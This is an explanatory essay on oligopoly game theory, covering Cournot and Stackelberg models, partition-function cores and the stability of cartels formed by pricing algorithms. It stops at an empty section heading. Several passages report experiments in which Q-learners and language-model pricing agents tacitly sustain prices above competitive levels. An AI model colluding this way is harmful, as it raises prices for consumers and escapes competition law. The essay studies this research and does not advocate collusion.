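# Does a leader-style deviation make cartels of pricing algorithms unstable? The core of oligopoly games and the evidence from learning agents

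## The market, the cartel and the argument to be tested

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions change the profits of the others. These sellers can usually earn more by acting together than by competing, and a group of firms that sets output or prices jointly is called a cartel. However, a member can often gain by deviating from the agreement. Non-cooperative game theory examines whether fear of retaliation deters each firm from doing so. In cooperative game theory, the question is whether the firms can divide the cartel's profit so that no group of them would do better by leaving. The core is the set of all such divisions, and it is empty if none exists.

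Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a traditional form of collusion in which two widget merchants meet in a tavern to discuss raising prices together. Such agreements have long been illegal. Many sellers now use learning algorithms, programs that repeatedly adjust prices as market data come in, and don't have to meet. If these programs end up keeping prices high, one line of reasoning suggests that their cartel would not be very stable, because a program that broke away and moved first could force the others to adapt to it.

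### Competing on quantity

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot introduced the standard model of quantity competition in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). In his example, two owners of identical springs supply the same market. Each controls only how much they sell themselves, and the total determines the price. An owner's best response is the quantity that maximises their own profit given what the other sells.

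Suppose the price equals 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If firm 1 sells q₁ and firm 2 sells q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response is q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. Quantities are strategic substitutes, because each firm's best response falls by half a unit for every extra unit its rival sells. Both firms are at a best response only when each produces 1/3, which makes the price 1/3 and each firm's profit 1/9. This is the one-period equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. Cournot also described how the firms could reach it. If one firm starts at 1/4 and the two adjust in turn, the successive outputs are 3/8, 5/16, 11/32 and so on, alternating above and below 1/3 and getting closer to it each time.

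A single owner of both springs would sell less than the two firms do in equilibrium. Joint profit is highest at a total output of 1/2, where the price is 1/2 and joint profit is 1/4. If the firms split this equally, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8, which is 12.5% more than in equilibrium. A full cartel is one in which all the firms in the market act together to maximize joint profit.

However, 1/4 is not a best response to 1/4. If one firm secretly raises its output to 3/8 while its partner keeps to the agreement, the price falls to 3/8 and the deviating firm earns 9/64, or about 0.141, instead of 0.125. The partner's profit drops to 3/32. Cournot observed that a producer who departs from the joint maximum benefits for a while, but the other then adjusts, and the two move further and further away from it. He concluded that the arrangement "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement".

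### Moving first

In Cournot's market the firms choose their outputs at the same time. In a 1934 book, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the timing so that one firm, the leader, commits to an output, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. In the example, the leader knows that the follower will produce (1 − q₁)/2, so the price will also be (1 − q₁)/2. The leader's profit is then q₁(1 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 1/2. The follower produces 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 against the follower's 1/16. Boyd (2022) shows in *Intermediate Microeconomics* that whenever two firms have straight-line demand and equal constant costs, the leader produces what a monopolist would, and the follower produces half of that.

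| Situation | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cartel | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Firm 1 cheats, firm 2 does not respond | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 | 3/32 |
| One-period equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Firm 1 leads, firm 2 follows | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The secret cheat and the leader both abandon the cartel output, but the cheat profits because its partner has not yet reacted, while the leader relies on the reaction. The leader raises its output so that the follower's best response is to keep its own output low. In this market, the leader earns exactly 1/8, the same as each firm earns in the cartel.

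The leader also has to commit to its output. Once the follower has chosen 1/4, the leader would do better to cut its output from 1/2 to 3/8. A follower who expected this cut would not have chosen 1/4. So the follower has to see the leader's output before choosing its own and believe that the leader will stick to it.

*Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2013) extends this timing from single firms to groups. Much earlier work on whether groups will leave a cartel assumed that the leavers and the remaining firms choose simultaneously. Currarini and Marini argue that sequential choice fits better when a group can commit to a joint plan and expects everyone else to observe its effects and respond optimally. In a leader-style deviation, the firms that leave the cartel (the breakaway group) commit to their quantity or price first and expect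 all other firms (the outsiders) to give their best responses. This has little in common with what business economists call price leadership, where one firm posts a high price and the others match or slightly undercut it.

### Competing on price

Shops and online sellers mostly set prices and let customers decide how much to buy. Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, raised this point in an 1883 review that covered Cournot's book, and the model of price competition is named after him. In Boyd's example, Target and Walmart sell the same games console, which costs each of them $300. If Target charges $399.99, Walmart can take every customer by charging slightly less. Target can then do the same, and the undercutting stops only at $300 or one cent above it. When two sellers offer identical goods, price competition therefore removes almost all the profit, whereas the two producers in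 Cournot's model keep a good deal of it.

Prices stay well above cost when the goods differ, because some customers will pay more for the seller they prefer. In another of Boyd's examples, each unit costs $10 to make and the equilibrium prices are $54 and $48. One firm's best price is $30 plus half of its rival's price, so it rises when the rival charges more. Prices of this kind are called strategic complements. Outsiders would therefore respond to a leader's price cut by cutting their own prices, whereas they would reduce their own output if a leader produced more.

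Most experiments with pricing algorithms use a market of differentiated goods, in which buyers divide among the sellers according to price and a few buy nothing. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, models one with four firms and a unit cost of 1. The one-period equilibrium price is 1.33, at which each firm earns a profit of 0.08. Joint profit is highest at a price of 2.05, where each firm earns 0.20. The temptation to cheat is larger than in the quantity example. A firm that undercuts to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's profit to 0.08.

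### How repetition can replace a contract

Cournot thought that a cartel needed a formal engagement. Most modern competition laws forbid such agreements, but firms that meet in the same market period after period can rely on the prospect of punishment instead. How well this works depends on how much the firms care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit received next period. A firm with δ = 0.9 treats a dollar next period as worth 90 cents now.

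Take the two-firm quantity market and suppose both firms follow a simple rule: produce 1/4 as long as everyone always has, and after any departure produce 1/3 for ever. A firm that keeps to the cartel earns 1/8 every period. A firm that cheats earns 9/64 once and 1/9 in every period after that. Averaged over time with the proper weights, staying is at least as good if

1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/64 + δ × 1/9,

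which holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. That number, which students derive in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* (2022), is the critical discount factor. Firms more patient than this can sustain the full cartel with no contract at all.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, gives a general formula for the critical value of δ. It is the gain from cheating (deviation profit minus cartel profit) divided by the difference between deviation profit and equilibrium profit. For n firms in the market above, this equals (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), which is 0.57 for three firms, 0.61 for four and 0.75 for ten, and approaches 1 as n grows. Two sellers of identical goods who compete on price need a δ of at least 1/2 to sustain a cartel.

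Each of these thresholds depends on the assumed punishment as well as on the market. Reverting to equilibrium for ever is a rather mild punishment, since each firm still earns 1/9 per period. Suppose instead that after any departure both firms produce 1 for a single period, which drives the price to zero, and then return to the cartel. If either firm fails to carry out the punishment, they repeat it. A firm that cheats then gains 1/64 today and loses 1/8 tomorrow, so even quite impatient firms, with a δ of only 1/8, can sustain the cartel.

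This account also shapes what economists mean by collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that high prices alone do not qualify, because sellers may simply have failed to find their best option. Collusion in the strict sense requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Even where such a scheme is possible, firms may not arrive at it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games covers which outcomes can last. A great many can, from near-competitive prices to near-monopoly ones. The outcome a market reaches depends on how the sellers learn.

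### Two kinds of pricing agent

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method, and the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues are the reference case for research on algorithmic collusion. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. The baseline market has two firms and 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the program's estimate of the long-run payoff from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell it just used by mixing the old estimate with a new one, which is the profit it earned plus δ times the highest estimate for the situation it is now in. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in order to learn, and does so less often over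 time. Learning typically takes several hundred thousand periods or more. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, but the proofs do not apply when the rival is also learning, because the environment then keeps changing.

A language-model agent needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 is told in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Its prompt includes the cost of production and a record of every firm's price and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. The model returns a price along with written plans and insights, which go into its next prompt and act as its memory. It isn't told how demand works or asked to cooperate, and it can communicate with its rivals only through prices. Lee's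 version limits the record to 20 periods and the plan and insight to 40 words each. Fish and colleagues list companies that have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu.

Neither Q-learners nor language-model agents simply play a best response to the rival's latest price. Bichler and colleagues compare language models with a range of conventional learning programs. They note that the conventional programs react to payoff statistics built up over many periods, while a language model may pass up a profitable undercut because it predicts lower prices from the rival later. In experiments, both Q-learners and language-model agents have reached prices above the one-period equilibrium, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that punishment is what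 keeps Q-learners' prices there.

To compare such results across markets, Calvano and colleagues rescale profit into what is now the usual collusion index:

Δ = (average profit per firm − equilibrium profit) / (full-cartel profit − equilibrium profit).

An index of 0 means that firms earn their one-period equilibrium profit, and 1 means that they earn the full cartel profit. In the quantity example, where these benchmarks are 1/9 and 1/8, the index is 0.44 for a period in which one firm cheats on an unresponsive partner. It is −1.25 for a period with a leader and a follower, even though the leader earns a full cartel share, because the index averages over the whole market and the follower earns so little. Lee's index also falls below zero when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that customers stop buying, so Lee reports a separate index based on prices.

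### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case that cartels of pricing agents are unstable comes down to three premises.

1. *The core is empty when a breakaway group can lead.* The full cartel in the two-firm market has a profit of 1/4 to divide. If each firm could count on more than 1/8 by leaving, no division would satisfy both. The premise is that the power to commit first raises the value of leaving so much that the cartel's profit cannot cover every group's claim.

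2. *Pricing agents are in the position of such leaders and followers.* Software can change a price very quickly, and on Amazon, as Calvano and colleagues mention, a seller can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. An agent that departs from the cartel price does so in full view of rivals whose programs will respond. On this premise, that makes the departing agent a Stackelberg leader and its rivals the followers.

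3. *A cartel with an empty core breaks down.* Currarini and Marini write that the stability of an industry-wide cartel can be formulated as the existence of divisions in the core. Where there are none, some group always has a reason to leave, whatever the cartel offers it. The premise is that a group with a reason to leave will in fact go, and that the high prices go with it.

If all three are true, high prices among pricing agents should last only until one agent, or a group of them, learns to lead.

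## The core when a breakaway group and its rivals choose at the same time

The first premise concerns what firms could earn by leaving the cartel. Cooperative game theory measures this by a group's worth, the total profit its members can expect if they cooperate only with each other. A division of the full cartel's profit is in the core if every possible group, including each single firm, receives in total at least its worth. A group that receives less can leave and make all its members better off.

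In the two-firm quantity market, each firm earns 1/9 outside the cartel, and the cartel has 1/4 to divide. Either firm would leave if it got less than 1/9, so the core contains every division that gives firm 1 between 1/9 and 5/36 and firm 2 the rest. This includes the equal split of 1/8 each.

If firm A leaves a cartel of three, B and C might remain a cartel of two or act independently, and A's profit depends on which they do. Because a single number per group cannot show this dependence, economists use a partition function, which gives each group's worth for every way the other firms may be grouped.

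To fill in the table, suppose again that the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If k groups compete and total output is Q, a group that sells q earns q(1 − Q). Selling slightly more brings in the price, 1 − Q, on each extra unit, but lowers the price on the q units the group already sells. These effects balance at q = 1 − Q, which is the group's best response. All groups therefore sell the same amount, 1/(k + 1). The price is also 1/(k + 1), so each group earns 1/(k + 1)². This formula does not depend on how many firms are in a group, so with constant costs a group of five competes exactly as a single firm would.

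| Grouping of firms A, B and C | Price | Profit of each group | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two together, one alone | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| All separate | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

A firm that leaves the cartel earns 1/9 if the other two stay together and only 1/16 if they split up. Finding the core requires an assumption about which of these the firm should expect.

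### Punishing, splitting up or staying together

The oldest approach assumes that the outsiders do whatever hurts the breakaway group most. Under the alpha assumption, the group chooses its output first and the outsiders respond. Under the beta assumption, the outsiders choose first. The order makes no difference here, because the outsiders can always produce enough to drive the price to zero. Every group short of the full cartel therefore has a worth of 0, and the core contains every division of the cartel's 1/4, even one that gives it all to firm A.

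Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, calls such threats "hardly credible", since outsiders who flood the market earn nothing. Currarini and Marini defend the assumption that outsiders would flood the market, but only as a way of calculating the least profit a group can secure. In a repeated market, firms may well accept a period of zero profit if the cartel resumes afterwards, but these outsiders would have to keep flooding the market for as long as the group stayed away.

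Under the gamma assumption, the outsiders split into single firms, and everyone chooses a best response at the same time. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, describes this as non-cooperation but not war. A firm that leaves alone earns 1/16 (0.063), less than an equal share of the cartel profit, which is 1/12 (0.083). Two firms that leave together earn 1/9 between them, compared with 1/6 if they stay. The gamma-core contains every division of the cartel profit that gives each firm at least 1/16, so one firm can receive as much as 1/8 while the others get 1/16 each.

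The delta assumption keeps the outsiders together as one group. A lone leaver now earns 1/9, which is more than its equal share of the cartel profit, 1/12. Keeping all three firms in the cartel would therefore take at least 1/3, but the cartel earns only 1/4, so the delta-core is empty. Currarini and Marini show that the same holds for any number of firms above two. A lone leaver always faces a single rival and earns 1/9, while an equal share of the cartel profit among n firms is 1/(4n).

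| Assumption | Worth of one firm | Worth of two firms | Core with three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta: outsiders do as much harm as they can | 0 | 0 | Every division |
| Gamma: outsiders split up | 1/16 | 1/9 | Divisions that give each firm at least 1/16 |
| Delta: outsiders stay together | 1/9 | 1/9 | Empty |

The delta assumption can also describe outsiders who don't react. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, study this case, which they regard as the moment just after a departure, before anyone has had time to regroup. They apply the same test to every other way of grouping the firms and find that in the Cournot market the core is empty for all of them. Even complete separation fails, because all the firms would gain by merging. An empty delta-core therefore doesn't show what would replace the full cartel.

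### Larger markets and unequal firms

Under the gamma assumption, the cartel also survives in larger markets. If s of the n firms leave together, they compete against the other n − s firms, each acting alone. There are then n − s + 1 competitors, so the breakaway group's worth is 1/(n − s + 2)².

With identical firms, it is enough to test the equal division. If any division is in the core, so is the same division with the firms' names swapped, and averaging over all possible swaps gives equal shares. The s leavers would receive s/(4n) under equal division, so they have no reason to go if

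s(n − s + 2)² ≥ 4n.

If m = n − s is the number of outsiders, the left side minus the right side is m(sm + 4(s − 1)). This is never negative, so equal division is always in the gamma-core. In a ten-firm market, a firm that left alone would get 0.008 instead of 0.025, and a group of nine would get 0.111 instead of 0.225.

Currarini and Marini cite Rajan's 1989 finding that the gamma-core is non-empty for two, three or four firms when costs rise with the square of output. Zhao proved in 1999 that oligopolistic markets have non-empty alpha- and beta-cores. This is a weaker result than a non-empty gamma-core because, as Chander shows, a group's worth under the alpha or beta assumption is never higher than under gamma.

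Chander's own theorem covers any number of firms with different, rising costs. It relies on the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a general test for whether a core is empty. In this test, the firms divide their time among groups, and all members of a group give it the same fraction of their time. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more in total than the full cartel. In the three-firm market under gamma, running each of the three pairs half the time yields 1/6, and staying separate all the time yields 3/16, both below the cartel's 1/4. Under delta, the three firms' separate claims total 1/3, which is more than 1/4, so the core is empty. Chander argues that under gamma the full cartel can always have each firm produce its average output from the timetable and earn at least as much in total as the timetable would.

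However, the proof assumes that each firm's revenue is concave in all the firms' outputs taken together, so the average of two output plans gives a firm at least the average of its revenues from the two. Straight-line demand violates this condition. With two firms, firm 1 earns 0 when the outputs are (0, 1/2) and 3/16 when they are (1/4, 0). Halfway between, at (1/8, 1/4), it earns 5/64, less than the average of 6/64. The proof therefore does not cover the market used here, although the algebra above settles the question for identical firms.

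Chan covers many of the remaining cases with a proof for linear demand and firms whose unit costs are constant but differ. Within each group, only the firm with the lowest cost produces, and it shares the profit with the other members. If every group would produce something no matter how the firms are grouped, the gamma-core is never empty. The delta-core is empty when the number of firms is very large. With more than two firms, it is also empty when demand is very high or costs are very close.

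Large cost differences can make the delta-core non-empty. Suppose that firm A produces at no cost while B and C each pay 1/3 per unit. By Chan's formula, A would earn 16/81 by leaving alone, and B or C only 1/81. These claims add up to 0.222, less than the cartel profit of 0.25. A pair can claim no more than its stronger member could alone, so the core is non-empty. If A's cost stays at zero and B and C have the same unit cost, the core is non-empty once that cost reaches 1/6.

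Chan also works out the partition function for price competition between sellers of identical goods. The group with the lowest cost serves the whole market at a price equal to the next-lowest group's cost. If three firms have unit costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the cheapest one earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on its own, whether or not the other two stay together. How the outsiders group themselves does not affect any group's worth, so the gamma and delta cores are the same. Chan shows that this core always contains the Shapley value, which pays each firm the average amount it adds to a group over all possible orders of joining.

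### Predicting how the outsiders will regroup

In Cournot markets with similar costs, whether the core is empty depends on what the outsiders do. With three identical firms, the gamma assumption fits the outsiders' own interest better than the delta assumption. If A leaves, B and C earn 1/16 each by splitting up (gamma) and 1/18 each by staying together (delta).

Whether the outsiders earn more together or apart depends on the number of firms. With five firms, the four outsiders earn 1/9 in total either way. With six, the five outsiders earn 1/9 (about 0.111) in total if they stay together, but only 5/49 (about 0.102) if they all split up. Neither assumption is obviously right for larger cartels, and economists have tried several ways to avoid choosing between them.

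Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, assume that firms cannot work out how the outsiders will regroup. The leavers treat every grouping as equally likely and choose a single output to suit all the possible groupings. In the three-firm market, a lone leaver gives equal odds to the other two staying together or splitting up. It expects a profit of about 0.0865, slightly more than its equal share of 0.0833, so the core is empty. The core remains empty with up to ten firms but is non-empty with eleven or more. With many outsiders, a leaver has little chance of facing a single rival. Ten outsiders can group themselves in 115,975 ways, and only one of these keeps them all together. The most common number of groups is five.

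In a second version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (*Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, 2012) give more weight to groupings that earn the outsiders more. They report that the core is then non-empty from twelve firms instead of eleven, although at eleven the two sides of their comparison differ only in the fifth decimal place. The shape of demand changes this minimum far more. They set the quantity sold to 1 − pᵇ, where p is the price, so demand is a straight line when b = 1. The core is non-empty with three or more firms when b = 0.5, but only with 205 or more when b = 2.

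The appeal to limited computing power is not very convincing for this market. Only the number of rival groups affects a leaver's profit, so a firm facing ten outsiders has ten cases to consider, not 115,975. The weights in the second version also depend on the unit of profit, because they are exponentials of the outsiders' total profit. In the paper's units, that total never exceeds 1/8, and the weights are nearly equal. In a much smaller unit, the same profits would be larger numbers, and almost all the weight would fall on the most profitable grouping, which has two outside groups. A lone leaver would then expect about 1/16, which is more than the equal share of 1/48 in a twelve-firm market, so the core that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos find to be non-empty would be empty.

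Chander instead tries to show that the outsiders would choose to split. In the 2010 paper's model, all firms start out separate, and each announces whether it will cooperate. Those that say yes form a group, then decide whether to keep or dissolve it. If all the firms end up separate, the process starts again. Suppose A refuses to cooperate in the three-firm market. B and C can settle for 1/18 each, or dissolve their group and try again for the full cartel, which would earn them 1/12 each. They do better by dissolving it. A foresees this and cooperates, because it cannot count on earning 1/9 while B and C restrict their output.

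This argument holds only if firms lose nothing by waiting and A can reverse its refusal. Chander contrasts it with a model by the economist Eric Maskin, in which a player can commit to staying out and leave the others to cooperate without it. In the three-firm Cournot market, such a commitment would not help A much, since B and C would rather split up anyway. With six firms, it could help A much more, because the other five would lose by splitting up completely.

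Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, uses the same idea to define the strong-core. A division of the cartel profit is in the strong-core if it meets two conditions. First, each firm must get at least what it would earn if all firms were separate. Second, in every grouping other than the full cartel and full separation, at least one group of two or more firms must earn no more than its members' combined share of the cartel profit. Members of such a group have a reason to break it up, even at a short-term loss, if they expect this to lead back to the full cartel. They leave one at a time until all firms are separate, and then every firm prefers to rejoin the cartel.

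Equal division always passes this test in the Cournot market with identical firms. If the firms form k groups, the largest contains at least n/k of them and would receive at least 1/(4k) in the cartel. As one of k competing groups it earns 1/(k + 1)², which is never more than 1/(4k). The strong-core is therefore non-empty for any number of firms. But this result requires firms to judge each step only by its final outcome. In the six-firm market, splitting up costs each of the five outsiders about 0.002 per period. They benefit only if the leaver then returns and restores the full cartel, which would give each of them about 0.019 more than before the split.

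In the recursive core, which Huang and Sjöström and later Kóczy developed, a group that leaves expects the outsiders to settle on an outcome in the core of the smaller game they then play among themselves. For three firms this gives the gamma outcome, because B and C split up. With four firms the outsiders also split up, so a lone leaver gets 1/25 instead of an equal share of 1/16.

With five firms, the prediction is no longer unique, because after one firm leaves, the other four have more than one stable arrangement. They can all separate and earn 1/36 each, or form two pairs and earn 1/32 each. The leaver earns 1/36 in the first case and 1/16 in the second, compared with an equal share of 1/20 in the full cartel, so it should leave only if it expects the others to form pairs. Abe and Funaki mention that Kóczy defined optimistic and pessimistic versions of the concept, which would give different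 answers here.

With six firms, a firm would leave the cartel even if it were pessimistic about how the other five would regroup. The five won't all separate, since they earn more together. They also won't form three or four groups, because some firm would then earn 1/50 or less and could get at least 1/49 by going alone. Staying together is stable, because if one of the five left, the other four would split up and its profit would fall from 1/45 to 1/49. The outsiders therefore form at most two groups, and the lone leaver earns at least 1/16, compared with an equal share of 1/24 in the cartel. The recursive core of the six-firm cartel is empty but Chander's strong-core is not, because the recursive core treats the departure as final, while the strong-core assumes that the outsiders split up to bring the leaver back.

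## The core when the breakaway group sets its quantity first

Both gamma and delta assume that a breakaway group chooses its output at the same time as the firms it left. Currarini and Marini (2001), in *A Sequential Approach to the Characteristic Function and the Core in Games*, argue that this assumption suits groups that announce their departure first, such as countries leaving treaty talks. Firms more often defect from a cartel by selling more or charging less. The other firms learn of the departure from the new output or price, and for a while they can only react to it, as a Stackelberg leader's followers do.

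A leader in the two-firm market earns exactly its cartel share of 1/8, so the first premise depends on what groups can earn by leading in larger markets.

### What a leading group earns

Suppose again that the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Of the n firms, s leave together and commit to a joint output L. The other m = n − s firms then respond individually.

The calculation starts with the outsiders. As before, each one's best response is to sell an amount equal to the price. If each sells q, the price is 1 − L − mq, and setting this equal to q gives

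q = price = (1 − L)/(m + 1).

The leaders know this, so they expect to earn L(1 − L)/(m + 1). The number of outsiders only scales this profit up or down, and the best choice is L = 1/2 in every case. That is also the output of the full cartel. The group's worth is therefore

1/(4(m + 1)) = 1/(4(n − s + 1)).

The core based on these worths is the leader core, which Currarini and Marini call the lambda-core. A group earns at least as much by leading as it does under gamma, because it could commit to its gamma output and the outsiders would then respond with theirs. Every division in the leader core is therefore also in the gamma-core.

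| Three-firm market | One firm | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Worth if all choose at the same time (gamma) | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| Worth if the group leads | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Equal share of the cartel profit | 1/12 | 1/6 |

### One division left

A lone leader earns 1/(4n), the same as an equal share of the cartel profit. Larger groups do worse by leaving. Under equal division, s firms receive s/(4n), so they gain nothing by leaving if s(n − s + 1) ≥ n, or equivalently (s − 1)(n − s) ≥ 0, which always holds. The equal split is therefore in the leader core. It is the only such division, because any other gives some firm less than 1/(4n), and that firm would earn more alone.

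So the first premise fails in the standard model. Currarini and Marini see the single division as an advantage, because the gamma-core allows very unequal divisions while the leader core contains only the one they call "most reasonable".

However, the n lone-leader claims add up to 1/4, the cartel's entire profit, so the core would be empty if monitoring the members used up even 1% of that profit. A firm also loses nothing by leaving. In the three-firm market, it earns 1/12 whether it stays or leaves, while the two firms it leaves behind drop from 1/12 to 1/36 each.

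Smaller cartels do not survive. If k of the n firms form a cartel and everyone chooses at the same time, each member earns 1/(k(n − k + 2)²). By the inequality used for the gamma-core, this is less than 1/(4n) whenever k is less than n, so any member would gain by leaving and setting its quantity first. Currarini and Marini (2013), in *Sequential play and cartel stability in cournot oligopoly*, likewise find that when defectors move first, only a cartel of all the firms is profitable. They report that this also holds for other profit functions, as long as demand is not too "log-concave", a condition that limits how the demand curve may bend.

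### Curved demand

The exact tie between a lone leader's profit and an equal share depends on demand being a straight line. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's demand curves, in which the quantity sold at price p is 1 − pᵇ, make this easy to check. The curve is straight when b is 1 and bows inwards when b is below 1. When b is above 1, it bows outwards, so as the quantity rises the price falls slowly at first and then steeply near the maximum quantity.

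The same two steps as before show that leaders again produce the full cartel's output. With m outsiders they earn the cartel profit multiplied by

(1 + bm)^(−1/b).

In a two-firm market with b = 1, a lone leader earns exactly half the cartel profit. With b = 0.5 it earns 44% of it, and the core contains a range of ways to divide the cartel profit. With b = 2 it earns 58%, and the core is empty because the cartel profit is too small to give both firms that share.

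The multiplier rises with b, so for any number of firms the leader core is empty if b is above 1 and non-empty otherwise. The gamma-core is non-empty for all these curves. In the two-firm market with b = 2, each firm would earn 46% of the total cartel profit if both chose at the same time, which is less than an equal share. In *The Core of Aggregative Cooperative Games with Externalities*, Stamatopoulos (2015) proves that the gamma-core is non-empty for identical players in a much wider class of games. He also notes that such results can fail once the deviating group leads.

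So when demand bows outwards, the first premise is correct, and the core is empty because the breakaway group can move first. Straight-line demand, which economists often use because it is easy to work with, lies exactly on the boundary between the two outcomes.

### Unequal costs

Differences in cost can also empty the leader core, even when demand is a straight line. Driessen, Lardon and Hou, in *Stackelberg Oligopoly Games*, study firms with constant but different unit costs. The price is a minus total output, where a is the demand intercept, the price at which nobody buys. A breakaway group produces only at its cheapest member, whose unit cost is c. Each outsider sells an amount equal to the price minus its own cost. If the outsiders' unit costs add up to C, the price is (a + C − L)/(m + 1), and the group's worth is

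[a + C − (m + 1)c]²/(4(m + 1)).

High costs among the outsiders help the leaders, because expensive followers sell less.

Driessen and colleagues prove that a group which leads together never earns more than its members would earn in total if each led alone. Only the claims of single firms therefore matter. If the cartel can pay every firm its lone-leader profit, no larger group has a reason to leave either, and the core consists of all the divisions that do so. It is non-empty when

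2a × (average cost − lowest cost) ≥ n(n + 2) × (variance of costs) + (average squared cost − lowest cost squared).

The proof assumes that a is at least 2n times the highest cost, which ensures that every outsider produces something.

In an example with four firms and a demand intercept of 100, A, B and C produce at no cost, and D has a unit cost of c. The full cartel produces only at A, B or C, so its profit is 2,500 whatever D's cost is.

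| D's unit cost | Lone-leader profit of A, B and C (each) | Lone-leader profit of D | Sum of claims | Leader core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 625 | 625 | 2,500 | Equal split only |
| 5 | 689 | 400 | 2,467 | Many divisions |
| 8 | 729 | 289 | 2,476 | Many divisions |
| 12 | 784 | 169 | 2,521 | Empty |

A small cost disadvantage for D makes the cartel more stable. At a cost of 5, D could earn 225 less by leading than it could with no costs, while A, B and C together could earn only 192 more. At a cost of 12, D could earn 456 less and the other three 477 more, so the cartel is less stable than with no costs. The two changes are equal at a cost of 200/19, or about 10.5. Beyond the range of the theorem, direct calculation shows that the core stays empty until D's cost reaches 25. At that cost, D can earn nothing even as a leader, and the only division in the core is an equal split among the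 other three.

A smaller cost gap is enough to empty the core when there are more firms. If one firm has unit cost c and the other n − 1 have zero cost, the core is non-empty only if c is at most 2a/(n² + n − 1). With ten firms and the same demand, this limit is 1.8, compared with a one-period equilibrium price of about 9.

Driessen, Hou and Lardon (2011), in *Stackelberg oligopoly TU-games*, summarize the condition as costs that are "not too heterogeneous". But the number of low-cost firms also matters. Suppose A produces at no cost, while B, C and D each have a unit cost of 12. The variance is the same as when only D has that cost, but the claims now add up to only 2,239, so the core is non-empty. The cartel gains more from moving production to its lowest-cost member when all the other firms have high costs. When several firms have equally low costs, each has a large claim, but the cartel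 needs only one of them to produce.

By contrast, Chan showed that cost differences do not empty the gamma-core as long as every group would produce something. With a cost gap like D's, letting the breakaway group set its quantity first can therefore empty a core that would otherwise contain many divisions of the profit.

### Outsiders that stay together

So far the outsiders have responded as single firms. If they stay together as one follower, a breakaway group of any size earns 1/8, the leader's profit in a two-firm market. With three or more identical firms, a firm that leaves alone therefore earns more than its equal share of the cartel's profit, 1/(4n). Giving every firm at least the 1/8 it could earn by leaving alone would take n/8, which is more than the cartel's total profit of 1/4, so the core is empty.

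The core is empty if even two outsiders stay together. If the outsiders form k groups, a lone leader earns 1/(4(k + 1)), which exceeds its cartel share unless all of them have split up (k = n − 1), when the two are equal. When all firms choose at the same time, some outsiders can stay together without making it profitable to leave alone. In a nine-firm market, a lone leaver then gains nothing as long as the other eight form at least four groups.

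The delta-core was already empty for identical firms, so leadership only adds to a claim that the cartel could not meet. But leadership also affects whether the outsiders want to stay together. With simultaneous choice in the three-firm market, B and C do better by splitting up, because A would respond to any restraint by producing more. Once A has committed to 1/2, it can no longer react, so B and C do better by staying together, earning 1/32 each instead of 1/36.

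The same is true with more outsiders. The demand that A leaves them is a smaller version of the original market, where they earn the most as a single cartel. The gamma result applies to this smaller cartel too, so an equal division among the outsiders is stable if any group that leaves it chooses its quantity at the same time as the rest. Chander's argument that splitting up would bring A back does not apply while A remains committed to its quantity. If the outsiders can renew their agreement, A should expect 1/8 and leave.

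The result changes if B can also commit to its quantity before C chooses, because leading is then worth less to A. With A committed to 1/2, B can commit to 1/4, and C's best response is 1/8. The price falls to 1/8, so A earns only 1/16, less than its cartel share of 1/12. B earns 1/32, the same as it would by sharing equally with C.

The equal-split result therefore depends on the assumption that when one firm leaves, all cooperation among the remaining firms ends but none of them tries to lead the others. This assumption may be reasonable if a defection destroys their trust in each other, but it is harder to defend if they are just as able to make agreements and commitments as the firm that left.

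### Rising marginal costs

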